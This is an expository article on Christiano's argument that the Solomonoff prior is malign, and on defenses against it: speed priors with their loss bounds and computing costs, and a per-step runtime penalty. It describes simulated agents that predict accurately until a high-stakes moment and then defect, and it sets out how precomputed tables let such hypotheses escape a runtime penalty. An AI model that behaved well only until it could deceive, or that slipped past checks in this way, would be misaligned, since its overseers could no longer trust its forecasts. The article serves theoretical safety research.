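# Speed priors, circuit-size priors and other defenses against malign hypotheses in induction

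## The Solomonoff prior and how simulated agents could corrupt its predictions

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of symbols. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s, and theorists still use it to model a predictor that starts with no knowledge of its subject and has unlimited computing power. The method treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, gives more weight to short programs, and discards those that the data contradict. No real machine can carry it out, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything. Computable functions can still approximate it more and more closely, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes.

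In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that simulated agents could manipulate predictions made with the Solomonoff prior. Some of the programs it considers simulate whole universes. Intelligent agents might arise in those universes and steer the output of their own simulation to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Researchers have since proposed several defenses, including priors that penalize slow or large computations, learners that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree, and infra-Bayesianism, a generalization of Bayesian learning.

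### Programs, weights and odds

A program here is a finite string of bits that a fixed universal Turing machine reads as instructions. A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it. A prior gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive. The posterior weight is the prior weight times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, rescaled so that all the posterior weights sum to one.

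Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write the Solomonoff prior of a finite string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. One way to picture the formula is to feed the machine fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the strings that could come next: the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1) divided by M(x).

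Suppose, for illustration, that only three programs exist.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 01010101… |
| B | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 01011111… |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 00000000… |

Program C starts with four times the weight of A, but the second bit of the data, 0101, rules it out. A and B both fit the data, so the odds between them stay at 2^(13−10), or 8 to 1. The predictor therefore gives the next bit a probability of 8/9 of being 0 and 1/9 of being 1. In general, if two programs fit the data equally well and one is k bits shorter, the posterior odds in its favor are 2^k to 1. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of about a thousand to one, 20 bits about a million to one, and 30 bits about a billion to one.

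Hypotheses may also be probabilistic. Troiani and Murfet point out that the sum includes samplers as well as deterministic programs. A sampler reads its code and then uses the remaining random bits to draw its output from a probability distribution. Data shift the odds between such hypotheses gradually. A hypothesis gains one bit on its rival whenever it gives the observed bit twice the probability that the rival gave. So a hypothesis that is 20 bits longer than its rival, but predicts better by an average of 0.01 bits per observation, catches up after 2,000 observations.

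The Solomonoff prior is valued largely for its guarantee about prediction errors. In the deterministic case, suppose a program of L bits generates the true sequence. M's sum always includes that program, so M gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−L), however long the sequence runs. That probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each true bit in turn. The shortfalls (one minus the probability of the true bit) can therefore total at most L × ln 2, or about 0.69L, over all time. For a true program of 100 bits, the limit is about 69. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the errors occur or how much harm any one of them does.

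All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines adds at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. Theorists often ignore constants, but each bit changes the odds by a factor of two, so a constant of 30 bits can change them by a factor of about a billion.

### The argument that the prior is malign

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains Christiano's argument, starting with an invented programming language. The language works like Python, except that every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Python's exec function runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type "exec" with each character repeated and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. If the designer had built safety features into the new language, nearly all the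 shortest programs would bypass them. More generally, the shortest program that produces an output may do so through some other system, with properties that nobody chose.

Xu lists four kinds of program that could predict what a certain person will type. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. The last simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and copies the result from them. Because the Solomonoff prior depends only on a program's length and not its running time, it does not penalize the larger simulations for their size. The initial conditions of a universe may well be simpler to write down than those of a planet. The extra length comes from the instruction for finding one person's keystrokes in all that space and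 time.

A program that simulates another universe can also be short. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbors. Xu roughly estimates that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals might take 16 bytes in total, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu also guesses that a predictor will have absorbed at least a megabyte of observations by the time somebody uses it for an important decision. Xu makes clear that these are guesses, but they suggest that the description of a universe with agents in it would be small compared with the observations.

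Agents in such a universe could work out that its laws are simple and infer that a Solomonoff predictor elsewhere would give it weight. They could find the places in their world where a short instruction would most likely read the output, take control of them, and write accurate forecasts of the predictor's data there to keep their program's weight high. Later they could write false predictions that serve their own ends. Such a hypothesis is malign because agents inside the computation choose its predictions. An honest hypothesis models the process that generates the data, and no agent in it chooses the output to influence the predictor's user.

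The malign hypothesis might outweigh the honest one because the agents need not predict well everywhere. They care only about predictors that guide important decisions and run on a universal machine under which the agents' own universe has a short description, so they can concentrate on predicting those cases accurately. Xu guesses that the choice of machine contributes a factor of a million to a billion and the importance of the decision another factor of a thousand. Together, these would give the malign hypothesis an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits, which an honest simulation of physics does not automatically get.

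Researchers dispute how much weight such hypotheses have. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a critic writes that the argument "never made sense to me", while in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former skeptic reports being partly persuaded. Defenses are worth examining as long as that weight might be large. Nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor, but a review posted beneath Xu's essay argues that the same attack threatens any sufficiently powerful system that favors simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason about what kinds of universe would contain simulators.

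### Why a good record does not help

Program B in the table outputs the same first four bits as A and then diverges. It is three bits longer than A because its code must include the instruction to diverge. This suggests a quick answer to Christiano: a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, so the prior gives it less weight.

Xu replies that the objection is mistaken, because a malign hypothesis needs no extra code to predict well for a while and then deceive. Its code specifies only a universe and a place to read from. The agents in that universe work out the plan themselves as the simulation runs, so it adds nothing to the length of the program and the usual complexity penalty doesn't apply to it.

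As long as the two hypotheses make the same predictions, each new observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds between them stay the same however many forecasts prove correct. The odds change only when the hypotheses disagree and the predictor then sees what happened, and the simulated agents choose when to disagree. A comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a forum post on defenses against malign hypotheses, concludes that attackers would presumably make their hypothesis diverge only at late times, so a long period of passive observation gives no protection.

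Once the agents defect and the true bit is observed, their hypothesis loses much of its weight. If it gave that bit zero probability, it is eliminated; if it gave it one chance in a thousand, it loses about ten bits relative to a benign hypothesis that gave it probability one. A malign hypothesis therefore cannot keep deceiving users for long, but a brief deception may be enough. The same post describes a case in which a person will sit in a sealed room and think for a year, and the predictor's users want to know now what the person will write at the end. If the forecast is a manipulative message and the users act on it, the harm is done months before the real text arrives.

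Errors of this kind do the most harm in environments that can't be restarted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) observe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake during learning can lead to an entirely different course of events, and that earlier formal work on imitation learning avoided this problem by studying environments that restart. A driving program can learn from its crashes if it gets a new car after each one, but not if it has only one car. The error guarantee from earlier offers little protection here. If the honest hypothesis is 10,000 bits long, the guarantee allows a total error of nearly 7,000, and one badly placed forecast adds at most 1 to that total.

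### Three tests for a defense

Each proposal can be judged by whether it lowers the weight or influence of malign hypotheses and whether it keeps the honest hypothesis. It can also be judged by how much accuracy it loses, how much computation it requires, and how many questions humans must answer.

What matters is the malign hypothesis's weight relative to the honest one, so a penalty of 40 bits on both leaves the odds between them unchanged. A hypothesis's influence can also change while its weight stays the same, depending on how the user turns the predictor's probabilities into a forecast. If program B from the earlier example is malign and has 1/9 of the posterior, a user who draws a forecast at random from those probabilities gets B's false bit one time in nine, while a user who always takes the likelier bit never gets it.

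Removing hypotheses in bulk is an easy way to remove malign ones, but it can also remove the honest one. The Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis that fits the observations, a principle that Troiani and Murfet trace to Epicurus. This lets in malign hypotheses, but it also makes the error guarantee hold for any computable truth. If a defense gives the honest hypothesis zero weight at the start, no amount of data can raise that weight, because updating only multiplies it. Proofs in this area commonly assume realizability, meaning that the true process is one of the hypotheses the learner considers, so they no longer apply when a defense violates that assumption.

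A milder defense keeps the honest hypothesis but gives it less weight. Each bit of weight it loses raises the bound on total error by about 0.69, so a penalty of 1,000 bits raises the bound by about 693. The bound doesn't measure other drawbacks, such as how often the learner has to consult a human. A learner that consulted a human at every step would be safe from malign hypotheses but useless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator that always asked would trivially satisfy their safety theorems, so they also prove that their imitator asks less and less often.

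Some proposals change the prior. The speed prior, for example, gives less weight to hypotheses that are slow to compute, in the hope that simulating a universe is slow. Xu also discusses changing the prior without adding a penalty, by making the choice of universal machine depend on precise historical data. Agents in other universes would then have to simulate that history in detail to learn which machine to target. If they cannot, they lose the advantage of targeting, and the honest hypothesis keeps its weight up to the constant between machines. Xu notes that this works only if such simulation is hard in every relevant universe and if agents in different universes cannot coordinate.

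Other proposals keep the prior and change how the learner uses the posterior. For example, the imitator proposed by Cohen and colleagues acts by itself only to the extent that its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise hands the decision to a human. Infra-Bayesian learning changes both. It replaces the single prior with a belief built from a convex set of measures, then values each option by its worst-case expectation over that set.

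The two kinds of intervention depend on each other. The comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* divides the problem into two tiers. The first is to bring the posterior weight of the correct hypothesis into the same range as the weights of the malign ones, and the second is to handle the remaining uncertainty well. A learner that defers when hypotheses disagree addresses the second tier, but it can fail if the first is unsolved. Suppose the correct hypothesis trails a malign one by 30 bits, so that its share of the posterior is about one in a billion. If the learner compares only hypotheses that hold at least a millionth of the posterior, it excludes the correct one. If the remaining malign hypotheses all give the same false forecast, the learner finds no disagreement and does not defer.

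## The speed prior: definitions, error bounds and the cost of computing it

A prior that penalizes slow programs has to weigh running time against program length. The usual method, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits, so each doubling of the time counts as much as one more bit of code. Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on this idea in 2002, and Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proposed a variant in 2016. Both are computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but they require an enormous amount of computation.

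### Levin complexity and the FAST procedure

Let t(p, x) be the number of steps that a program p of ℓ(p) bits takes to print x. The Kt cost of the computation is

ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x).

The Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x), is the lowest value, among all programs that print x, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. This sum is 110 for a 100-bit program that prints x in 1,024 steps, and also for a 90-bit program that takes about a million steps.

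Levin complexity (Kt) is computable, unlike the length of the shortest program for x. A limit on Kt restricts both program length and running time, so it leaves only finitely many computations to check.

In phase i, Schmidhuber's FAST procedure runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps. In phase 12, for example, a 2-bit program gets 1,024 steps, a 10-bit program gets four and a 12-bit program gets one. Phase 13 restarts these programs and gives each twice as many steps. A program p that needs t steps to print x does so in phase i exactly when ℓ(p) + log₂ t is at most i. Kt(x) is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that print x, so x first appears in phase ⌈Kt(x)⌉.

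FAST is a modified form of Levin's universal search, a method for solving problems whose answers are quick to check. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the method with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and take at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin's search runs all programs at once and gives each program p a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the time, where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 1984) states that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any such problem as quickly as the fastest algorithm for it, up to a constant factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that this factor can be huge. A 100-bit program, for example, gets one step in every 2^100, or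 about 10^30.

### From FAST to a prior

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) wanted a prior that a machine could compute and that fit his idea of simplicity. He was not trying to exclude malign hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, as long as a short program for them exists, and Schmidhuber thought this conflicted with the ordinary meaning of "simple". *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) says that his measure is based on the fastest way of describing an object rather than the shortest.

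He also assumed that a deterministic program generates the physical world, and that whatever runs the program has limited resources. From this he postulated that the total prior probability of all data that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he defends the postulate by analogy with a personal computer, which generates most of its data in microseconds, a few files in hours and very few in days.

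The prior follows from the postulate and FAST. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so it should get half the probability, and phase i gets a weight of 2^(−i). Within a phase, each program whose output begins with x contributes 2^(−ℓ(p)), just as it does in the Solomonoff prior. Schmidhuber's prior is therefore

S_Fast(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x during phase i.

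Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, put this into a form without phases. Suppose a program has a Kt cost of c, a whole number. It prints x in phase c and in every later phase, and the weights of those phases add up to 2^(−c) + 2^(−c−1) + … = 2 × 2^(−c). By the definition of Kt cost, 2^(−c) equals 2^(−ℓ(p)) divided by t(p, x). Multiplying by the program's weight within each phase, another 2^(−ℓ(p)), gives

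S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

correct to within a factor of two. Their own variant applies Levin's exchange rate directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

In S_Kt, a program with Kt cost k has weight 2^(-k). S_Fast penalizes length twice, because a longer program gets a smaller share of FAST's time, which delays its first appearance, and has a lower weight in every phase where it appears.

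The double counting is easier to see in GUESS, a sampling procedure that Schmidhuber describes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the report on which he based the 2002 paper. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a time limit of 2^i steps. It then runs a universal machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the time limit. These tosses produce program p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). By then the limit has halved ℓ(p) times, so p can finish only if the original limit was at least 2^ℓ(p) × t(p, x), which has a probability of about 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x). The product of the two probabilities is the program's weight in S_Fast, to within a factor of two. Without the halving, the original limit only has to be at least t(p, x), and the product is the program's weight in S_Kt, to within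 the same factor.

S_Kt also obeys Schmidhuber's postulate. Let C be the set of strings that no program can print within t steps but whose shorter prefixes can all be printed within t steps. Every string that can't be printed within t steps begins with a member of C, so the total probability of such strings is the sum of S_Kt(x) over C. Any program p that prints a member of C takes more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t. No member of C is a prefix of another, so none of these programs is a prefix of another either, and a sequence of coin tosses can spell out at most one of them. Their weights 2^(−ℓ(p)) therefore add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), and the total probability is at most 1/t.

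Data that take more than a billion steps to compute thus share at most a billionth of the prior. Slow programs can still have more than a billionth of the posterior, because the observations may have a very low prior probability. If that probability is 2^(−1,000), a slow program that prints the observations and has a weight of 2^(−1,010) has about a thousandth of the posterior.

### Two programs under three priors

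Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 100 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, and the other is 60 bits long but takes 2^70. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the 100-bit program would finish in about a microsecond and the 60-bit program in about 37,000 years.

| Prior | Weight of the 100-bit program | Weight of the 60-bit program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−100) | 2^(−60) | 2^40 to 1 for the 60-bit program |
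| S_Kt | 2^(−110) | 2^(−130) | 2^20 to 1 for the 100-bit program |
| S_Fast | 2^(−210) | 2^(−190) | 2^20 to 1 for the 60-bit program |

Despite its name, S_Fast favors the slow program here. It penalizes the extra 60 doublings of running time, but it counts the 40-bit difference in length as 80 bits. In general, if one program is d bits shorter than another, S_Kt favors the longer program once the shorter one is more than 2^d times slower, while S_Fast does so only once the shorter one is more than 2^(2d) times slower. This matters for a malign hypothesis that simulates a universe, since its program may be short and very slow.

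The running time in these formulas is the time needed to print all the data so far, so it grows as observations arrive. Under a speed prior, unlike under the Solomonoff prior, the odds between two programs can therefore change even while they make the same predictions. Suppose one program prints n bits in n steps and a rival takes n² steps to print the same bits. After a million bits, the odds against the rival have grown by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits. If the rival is slower only by a constant factor, the odds stay fixed.

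Schmidhuber proved for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues for S_Kt, that only fast programs matter in the long run. Suppose a program of L bits prints the first n symbols within f(n) steps. In S_Kt, all the programs that need at least g(n) steps have a combined weight of at most 2^L × f(n)/g(n) times that program's weight. If g grows faster than f, this ratio goes to zero, though possibly very slowly. For a 100-bit program, the bound is useful only once the rivals are more than 2^100 times slower. If the rivals take n² steps and the program takes n, that requires more than 2^100 observations. A single rival of similar length would fall behind much sooner, since the bound covers all the slow programs together.

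### How many errors the speed priors make

When a program of L bits generates a deterministic sequence, the Solomonoff prior's total shortfall is at most about 0.69L. S_Kt gives the observed data a probability of at least 2^(−L)/t, where t is the time the program has taken so far, so its total shortfall is at most about 0.69 × (L + log₂ t). For S_Fast, the limit is about 0.69 × (2L + log₂ t).

If the true program is 100 bits long and needs n² steps to print n symbols, it has run for about 2^40 steps after a million symbols. The limit is then about 69 for the Solomonoff prior, 97 for S_Kt and 166 for S_Fast. Each tenfold increase in the data raises the limit for each speed prior by about 4.6 and doesn't change the limit for the Solomonoff prior.

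The same reasoning covers any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The logarithm of the running time is then at most a constant times log n, so the total loss grows at most logarithmically. Filan and colleagues prove this for both S_Kt and S_Fast. If the running time instead doubles with every symbol, log₂ t grows linearly with n and the limit becomes useless.

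Many real sequences contain noise, and for these Filan and colleagues prove a more general theorem about S_Kt. It applies when the data come from a probability distribution μ that is estimable in polynomial time, which means that a polynomial-time program can compute the probabilities to within a constant factor. At each step the predictor makes a guess and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The theorem compares its expected total loss after n steps, L_S, with the loss L_μ of an ideal predictor that knows μ:

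L_S − L_μ ≤ 2D + 2√(L_μ × D), where D = O(log n).

D is the expected natural logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under μ to their probability under S_Kt. It is O(log n), which means it grows no faster than a constant multiple of log n. For the Solomonoff prior, the corresponding quantity stays below a constant.

If D is 50 and the ideal predictor makes 100,000 mistakes in a million guesses, the theorem limits S_Kt to about 4,600 extra mistakes, an increase of less than 5%. If the ideal predictor makes no mistakes, the limit is 100. In the worst case the extra loss grows like √(n log n), so the extra loss per guess still goes to zero. However, the hidden constants depend on μ. If the true process has a long description, D can be large from the start, and the bound may be useful only after many observations.

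The proof turns the distribution μ into a program that reads random bits. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, with widths equal to the outputs' probabilities. It treats its input bits as the binary digits of a point in the interval and prints the output whose segment contains that point. An output of probability q needs about log₂(1/q) input bits, so S_Kt gives it a weight of about q, divided by a constant and by the running time. Because the running time is polynomial, log S_Kt falls below log μ by at most a logarithmic term.

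The same proof fails for S_Fast because S_Fast also counts the input bits twice. Consider 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Any particular result has a true probability of 2^(−1,000). The program needs about 1,000 bits of input to reproduce it, so S_Kt gives it a weight near 2^(−1,000) and S_Fast a weight near 2^(−2,000). The gap between S_Fast and the true distribution widens by about one bit per toss, so D can grow in proportion to n, and the theorem's formula then gives no useful error bound.

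This leaves open whether S_Fast predicts noisy data badly or the proof method is too weak. For a fair coin, the double counting lowers the weight of heads and tails equally, so rescaling the probabilities would still give each a half. For a biased coin, a heuristic calculation suggests that S_Fast would be overconfident, though it would still pick the more likely side. If heads is nine times as likely as tails, squaring those odds gives 81 to 1. Filan and colleagues suspect that their theorem about noisy sequences is false for S_Fast, and the question still appears to be open.

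Before their paper, the only known loss bounds for S_Fast covered data drawn from a prior like Schmidhuber's. His view of physics makes that restriction less odd. In the lecture he predicts that apparently random events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, will turn out to follow a fast pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks like noise. If so, the theorem about deterministic sequences might be enough. He also predicts that large-scale universal quantum computation will not work well because it would take too many resources. Someone who rejects these assumptions has reason to prefer S_Kt, which has a guarantee for genuine noise.

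### What it costs to compute them

Nobody can run every program forever to compute S_Fast or S_Kt, but running FAST for long enough approximates either to any desired accuracy. Filan and colleagues work out how long that takes.

| Task | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the prior for an arbitrary string | Exponential time is enough | Doubly exponential time is enough |
| Do so along a sequence computable in polynomial time | Polynomial time is enough | Exponential time is enough |

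For S_Fast, the contributions after the first k phases total at most 2^(−k). A string of n bits has an S_Fast weight of at least about 2^(−2n), because a program can contain the string and print it. So roughly 2n phases are enough to find most of the weight, which takes about 2^(2n) steps, leaving aside smaller factors. This is about a trillion steps for a 20-bit string and about 10^60 for a 100-bit string.

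S_Kt takes much longer to compute because long programs lose less of their weight. There are 2^(k+1) programs of k+1 bits, and each might finish in as few as k+1 steps. Together they could contribute up to 1/(k+1), so the weight that remains after k phases may shrink only in proportion to 1/k. A 20-bit string may have an S_Kt weight of about a millionth. To be sure of finding most of that weight, the procedure has to run for more than a million phases, and the millionth phase alone takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps. The double counting that invalidates the proof about noisy data therefore also makes S_Fast faster to compute.

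Computation is faster along easy sequences, but the constants are large. When a program of L bits generates the sequence, the number of steps that S_Fast requires is polynomial in n but includes a factor of 2^(2L), which is 2^200 for a 100-bit program.

All these times are upper limits, since a faster algorithm might exist. Filan and colleagues rule out any polynomial-time algorithm that approximates either prior closely on every string. With such an algorithm, one could construct a polynomial-time sequence that always does the opposite of what the prior predicts, which would contradict the error guarantees. The time required is therefore more than polynomial and at most exponential or doubly exponential, but its exact value is unknown.

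A predictor can run in polynomial time if the user fixes its limits in advance. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. The user of Vovk's method chooses a polynomial limit on the time to compute each probability and a logarithmic limit on how much of the hypothesis the computation may read. The method then predicts well for every distribution within those limits but may fail on one that needs a slightly larger polynomial, whereas S_Kt covers every polynomial at once. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) also gives up generality to save time, replacing the full speed prior with a finite version that considers only programs of a fixed length.

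### Later results on efficient prediction

Computing Levin complexity is a simpler task than computing a whole prior, but its difficulty is also unsettled. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide if a string's Levin complexity is below a given number. In *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, Brandt (2024) develops a way of showing, without unproven assumptions, that deterministic linear time is not enough, which is still far from ruling out polynomial time.

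Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that an efficient predictor could match S_Kt. A stream cipher expands a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose a program containing both the cipher and the key is 10,000 bits long. S_Kt would learn to predict the cipher's output with a total shortfall of about 7,000, even over millions of bits. A polynomial-time method that could do the same would break the cipher.

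*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) states the general result that efficient universal extrapolation, which means continuing a sequence from any efficient source, is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Nobody has proved that they exist, but if they do, the obstacle affects typical outputs of an ordinary cipher as well as sequences designed to defeat a particular predictor.

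In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, a more recent paper, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a polynomial-time counterpart to Solomonoff induction that also handles noisy sources. They assume there is an efficient way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. That assumption would rule out one-way functions, which secure ciphers require, so the algorithm does not work if secure ciphers exist.

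A survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describes a prior that is the distribution of outputs from a random program with a fixed time limit t. S_Kt is close to a weighted average of such distributions over all time limits, because in the sampling procedure without halving, each doubling of the limit halves its probability. Using a fixed limit is simpler, but the user has to choose it.

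Sampling the next symbol directly, given the whole history, can take time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is how much shorter its description becomes once the time limit is removed. For a source with a description of s bits, the depth of the whole history can be of order s. The algorithm therefore divides the history into blocks. It gives the random programs the earlier blocks as extra input and requires them to reproduce only the symbols seen so far in the current block. Given the earlier blocks, the depth of a typical new block is only of order log t. Time exponential in log t is polynomial in t, so sampling becomes feasible. The error per block is also of order log t, so making the blocks long enough keeps the error per symbol small.

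The efficient algorithm needs far more data than Solomonoff induction. Let ε be the permitted error in the predicted probabilities and δ the fraction of positions at which the error may be larger. Solomonoff induction needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations. The proven requirement for the efficient algorithm is roughly s/(ε⁶δ⁵) one-bit observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With s = 100 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, these come to about 100,000 and 10 trillion observations, ignoring constants. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can work with nearly as few observations as Solomonoff induction under the same assumption.

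## Does a runtime penalty remove hypotheses that simulate whole universes?

A program that simulates a universe until intelligent life evolves and learns to predict events in ours would run for an extremely long time. A prior that penalizes running time gives such a program less weight, by an amount that depends on the form of the penalty. A logarithmic penalty takes away a few hundred bits, which the program's short length may offset, while a penalty on every step can take away trillions. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen discussed a per-step penalty with Paul Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argued that simulated agents might still get around it.

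### A logarithmic penalty

Suppose a malign hypothesis takes 10^60 times as long as the honest one to print the same data. The base-2 logarithm of 10^60 is about 199, so S_Kt lowers the malign hypothesis's weight by about 199 bits relative to the honest one, which is the size of about 25 characters of ordinary text. The malign hypothesis still has the greater weight if its program is 200 bits shorter.

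Because S_Fast counts length twice, a saving of 100 bits is enough there to make up for the same slowdown.

| Slowdown relative to the honest program | Saving in length that offsets it under S_Kt | Saving that offsets it under S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 66 bits | 33 bits |
| 10^60 | 199 bits | 100 bits |
| 10^120 | 399 bits | 199 bits |

Nobody knows how many bits the simulators save. The rough estimate in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* for the size of a universe with agents in it spans about 7,900 bits, 40 times the penalty. The length of the honest program is just as uncertain. If it simulates our universe, it also has to locate the data there. Picking out one cubic meter and one second from the history of the observable universe takes about 326 bits if every location and time takes the same number of bits to specify.

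If the two programs are otherwise equally long and the agents' only advantage comes from concentrating on important predictions, a penalty of 199 bits would be more than enough, since Xu guesses that this advantage is 30 to 40 bits. But if the agents also work out the location of the data for themselves, their program can omit most of the bits needed to specify it, and the penalty may be too small. The review beneath Xu's essay supports the second view, arguing that malign hypotheses gain their advantage by using fewer bits to specify the rules that connect a physical world to the predictor's observations, and that the attack therefore applies to speed priors too.

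The figure of 10^60 also depends on the honest program being fast, but an honest program that simulates our universe from its beginning is very slow. If the agents live in a smaller universe and predict ours approximately, S_Kt could favor the malign program on speed as well as length.

The limit theorem that Filan and colleagues proved for S_Kt applies to programs whose running time grows faster than the honest program's. A simulated civilization may instead take a long time to start and then predict at an ordinary speed, and the theorem does not rule out that case. If the honest program's running time grows in proportion to the data, each tenfold increase in the data reduces the simulation's penalty relative to the honest program by about 3.3 bits, until the startup time no longer matters.

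The agents have to take control of their universe and study other universes before they can predict anything useful. Xu thinks this might take long enough for other programs to dominate, but a program that simulates a universe with very fast agents might still outweigh them.

### A penalty on every step

Cohen's draft described a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to earn reward. The learner considers many world-models, each a Turing machine that predicts observations and rewards from the learner's actions. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable world-model and plans using only that one. The prior multiplies each world-model's weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the maximum number of computation steps the model may use per episode and β is between 0 and 1.

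With β = 0.999, each step adds only about 0.0014 bits to the penalty. The total is smaller than a logarithmic penalty for short computations, but it soon becomes far larger as the number of steps grows.

| Steps | Logarithmic penalty | Penalty with β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 1,443 bits |
| 10^15 | 50 bits | 1.4 trillion bits |
| 10^60 | 199 bits | 1.4 × 10^57 bits |

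No plausible reduction in length could offset the last figure. This penalty would remove a malign hypothesis that had to simulate a whole universe during an episode, but Christiano pointed out that malign hypotheses would not have to do this.

### Precomputing the answers

The draft measured the complexity of a world-model by the length of the shortest program that prints a description of its Turing machine. It penalized the steps the machine takes during an episode, but not the steps the program takes to print the description. The program can therefore do the slow work while it prints the description, without penalty.

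Christiano worked through an example in which a plain simulation of physics, including the person who interacts with the learner, needs at least 10^15 steps per episode. With β = 0.999, its weight falls by a factor of about exp(10^12). A second program contains the same physics, but it computes the predictions for the first N episodes for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and stores them in a table inside the machine. During an episode the machine only has to look up the next entry. The table may be astronomically large, but its description is short because it is just the program that generates the table. This description is longer than that of the plain simulation by a few bits for the instruction to build the table, plus the bits needed to specify N.

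A short program can specify a very large number. A few hundred bits are enough for 10^(10^100), for example. The busy beaver function BB(k) is the largest number that any program of at most k bits can print before it halts, and it eventually exceeds every computable function. The table may cover more episodes than necessary, so the program can use any number that is large enough. As long as the learner has run for fewer than BB(10^12) episodes, some program of at most 10^12 bits specifies such a number, and precomputation adds less penalty than it avoids. The runtime penalty therefore has its intended effect only after about BB(10^12) episodes.

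An honest program and a malign one can both use this method. A malign program can run the whole history of its universe while it is writing the machine and put the agents' forecasts in the table. Both programs then avoid the penalty by adding a few bits, and the odds between them return to roughly their values under the Solomonoff prior. Cohen's theorem about the limit still held, since BB(10^12) is finite, but it gave no protection in any period that matters.

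Cohen agreed. He gave about a one-in-five chance that simulated agents would in fact dominate the draft's prior at some finite time, and called that far too high. One reason he didn't go higher was that the learner uses only its most probable model. If it took a weighted average of models, many malign hypotheses with small weights could together shift a forecast, but here one of them must outrank every other hypothesis. Christiano doubted that this helped much, since for most possible laws of physics the simplest accurate model might contain agents, and they didn't settle the question.

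### Charging for the construction

Cohen proposed to penalize the construction as well. In the repaired version, the weight of a machine with description s includes the factor

Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × β^(c × T(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print s, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, T(p) is the number of steps it takes, and c sets the price of a construction step relative to a step during an episode. Cohen suggested β = 0.9 and c = 1/20. A step during an episode then costs 0.15 bits and a construction step 0.0076 bits.

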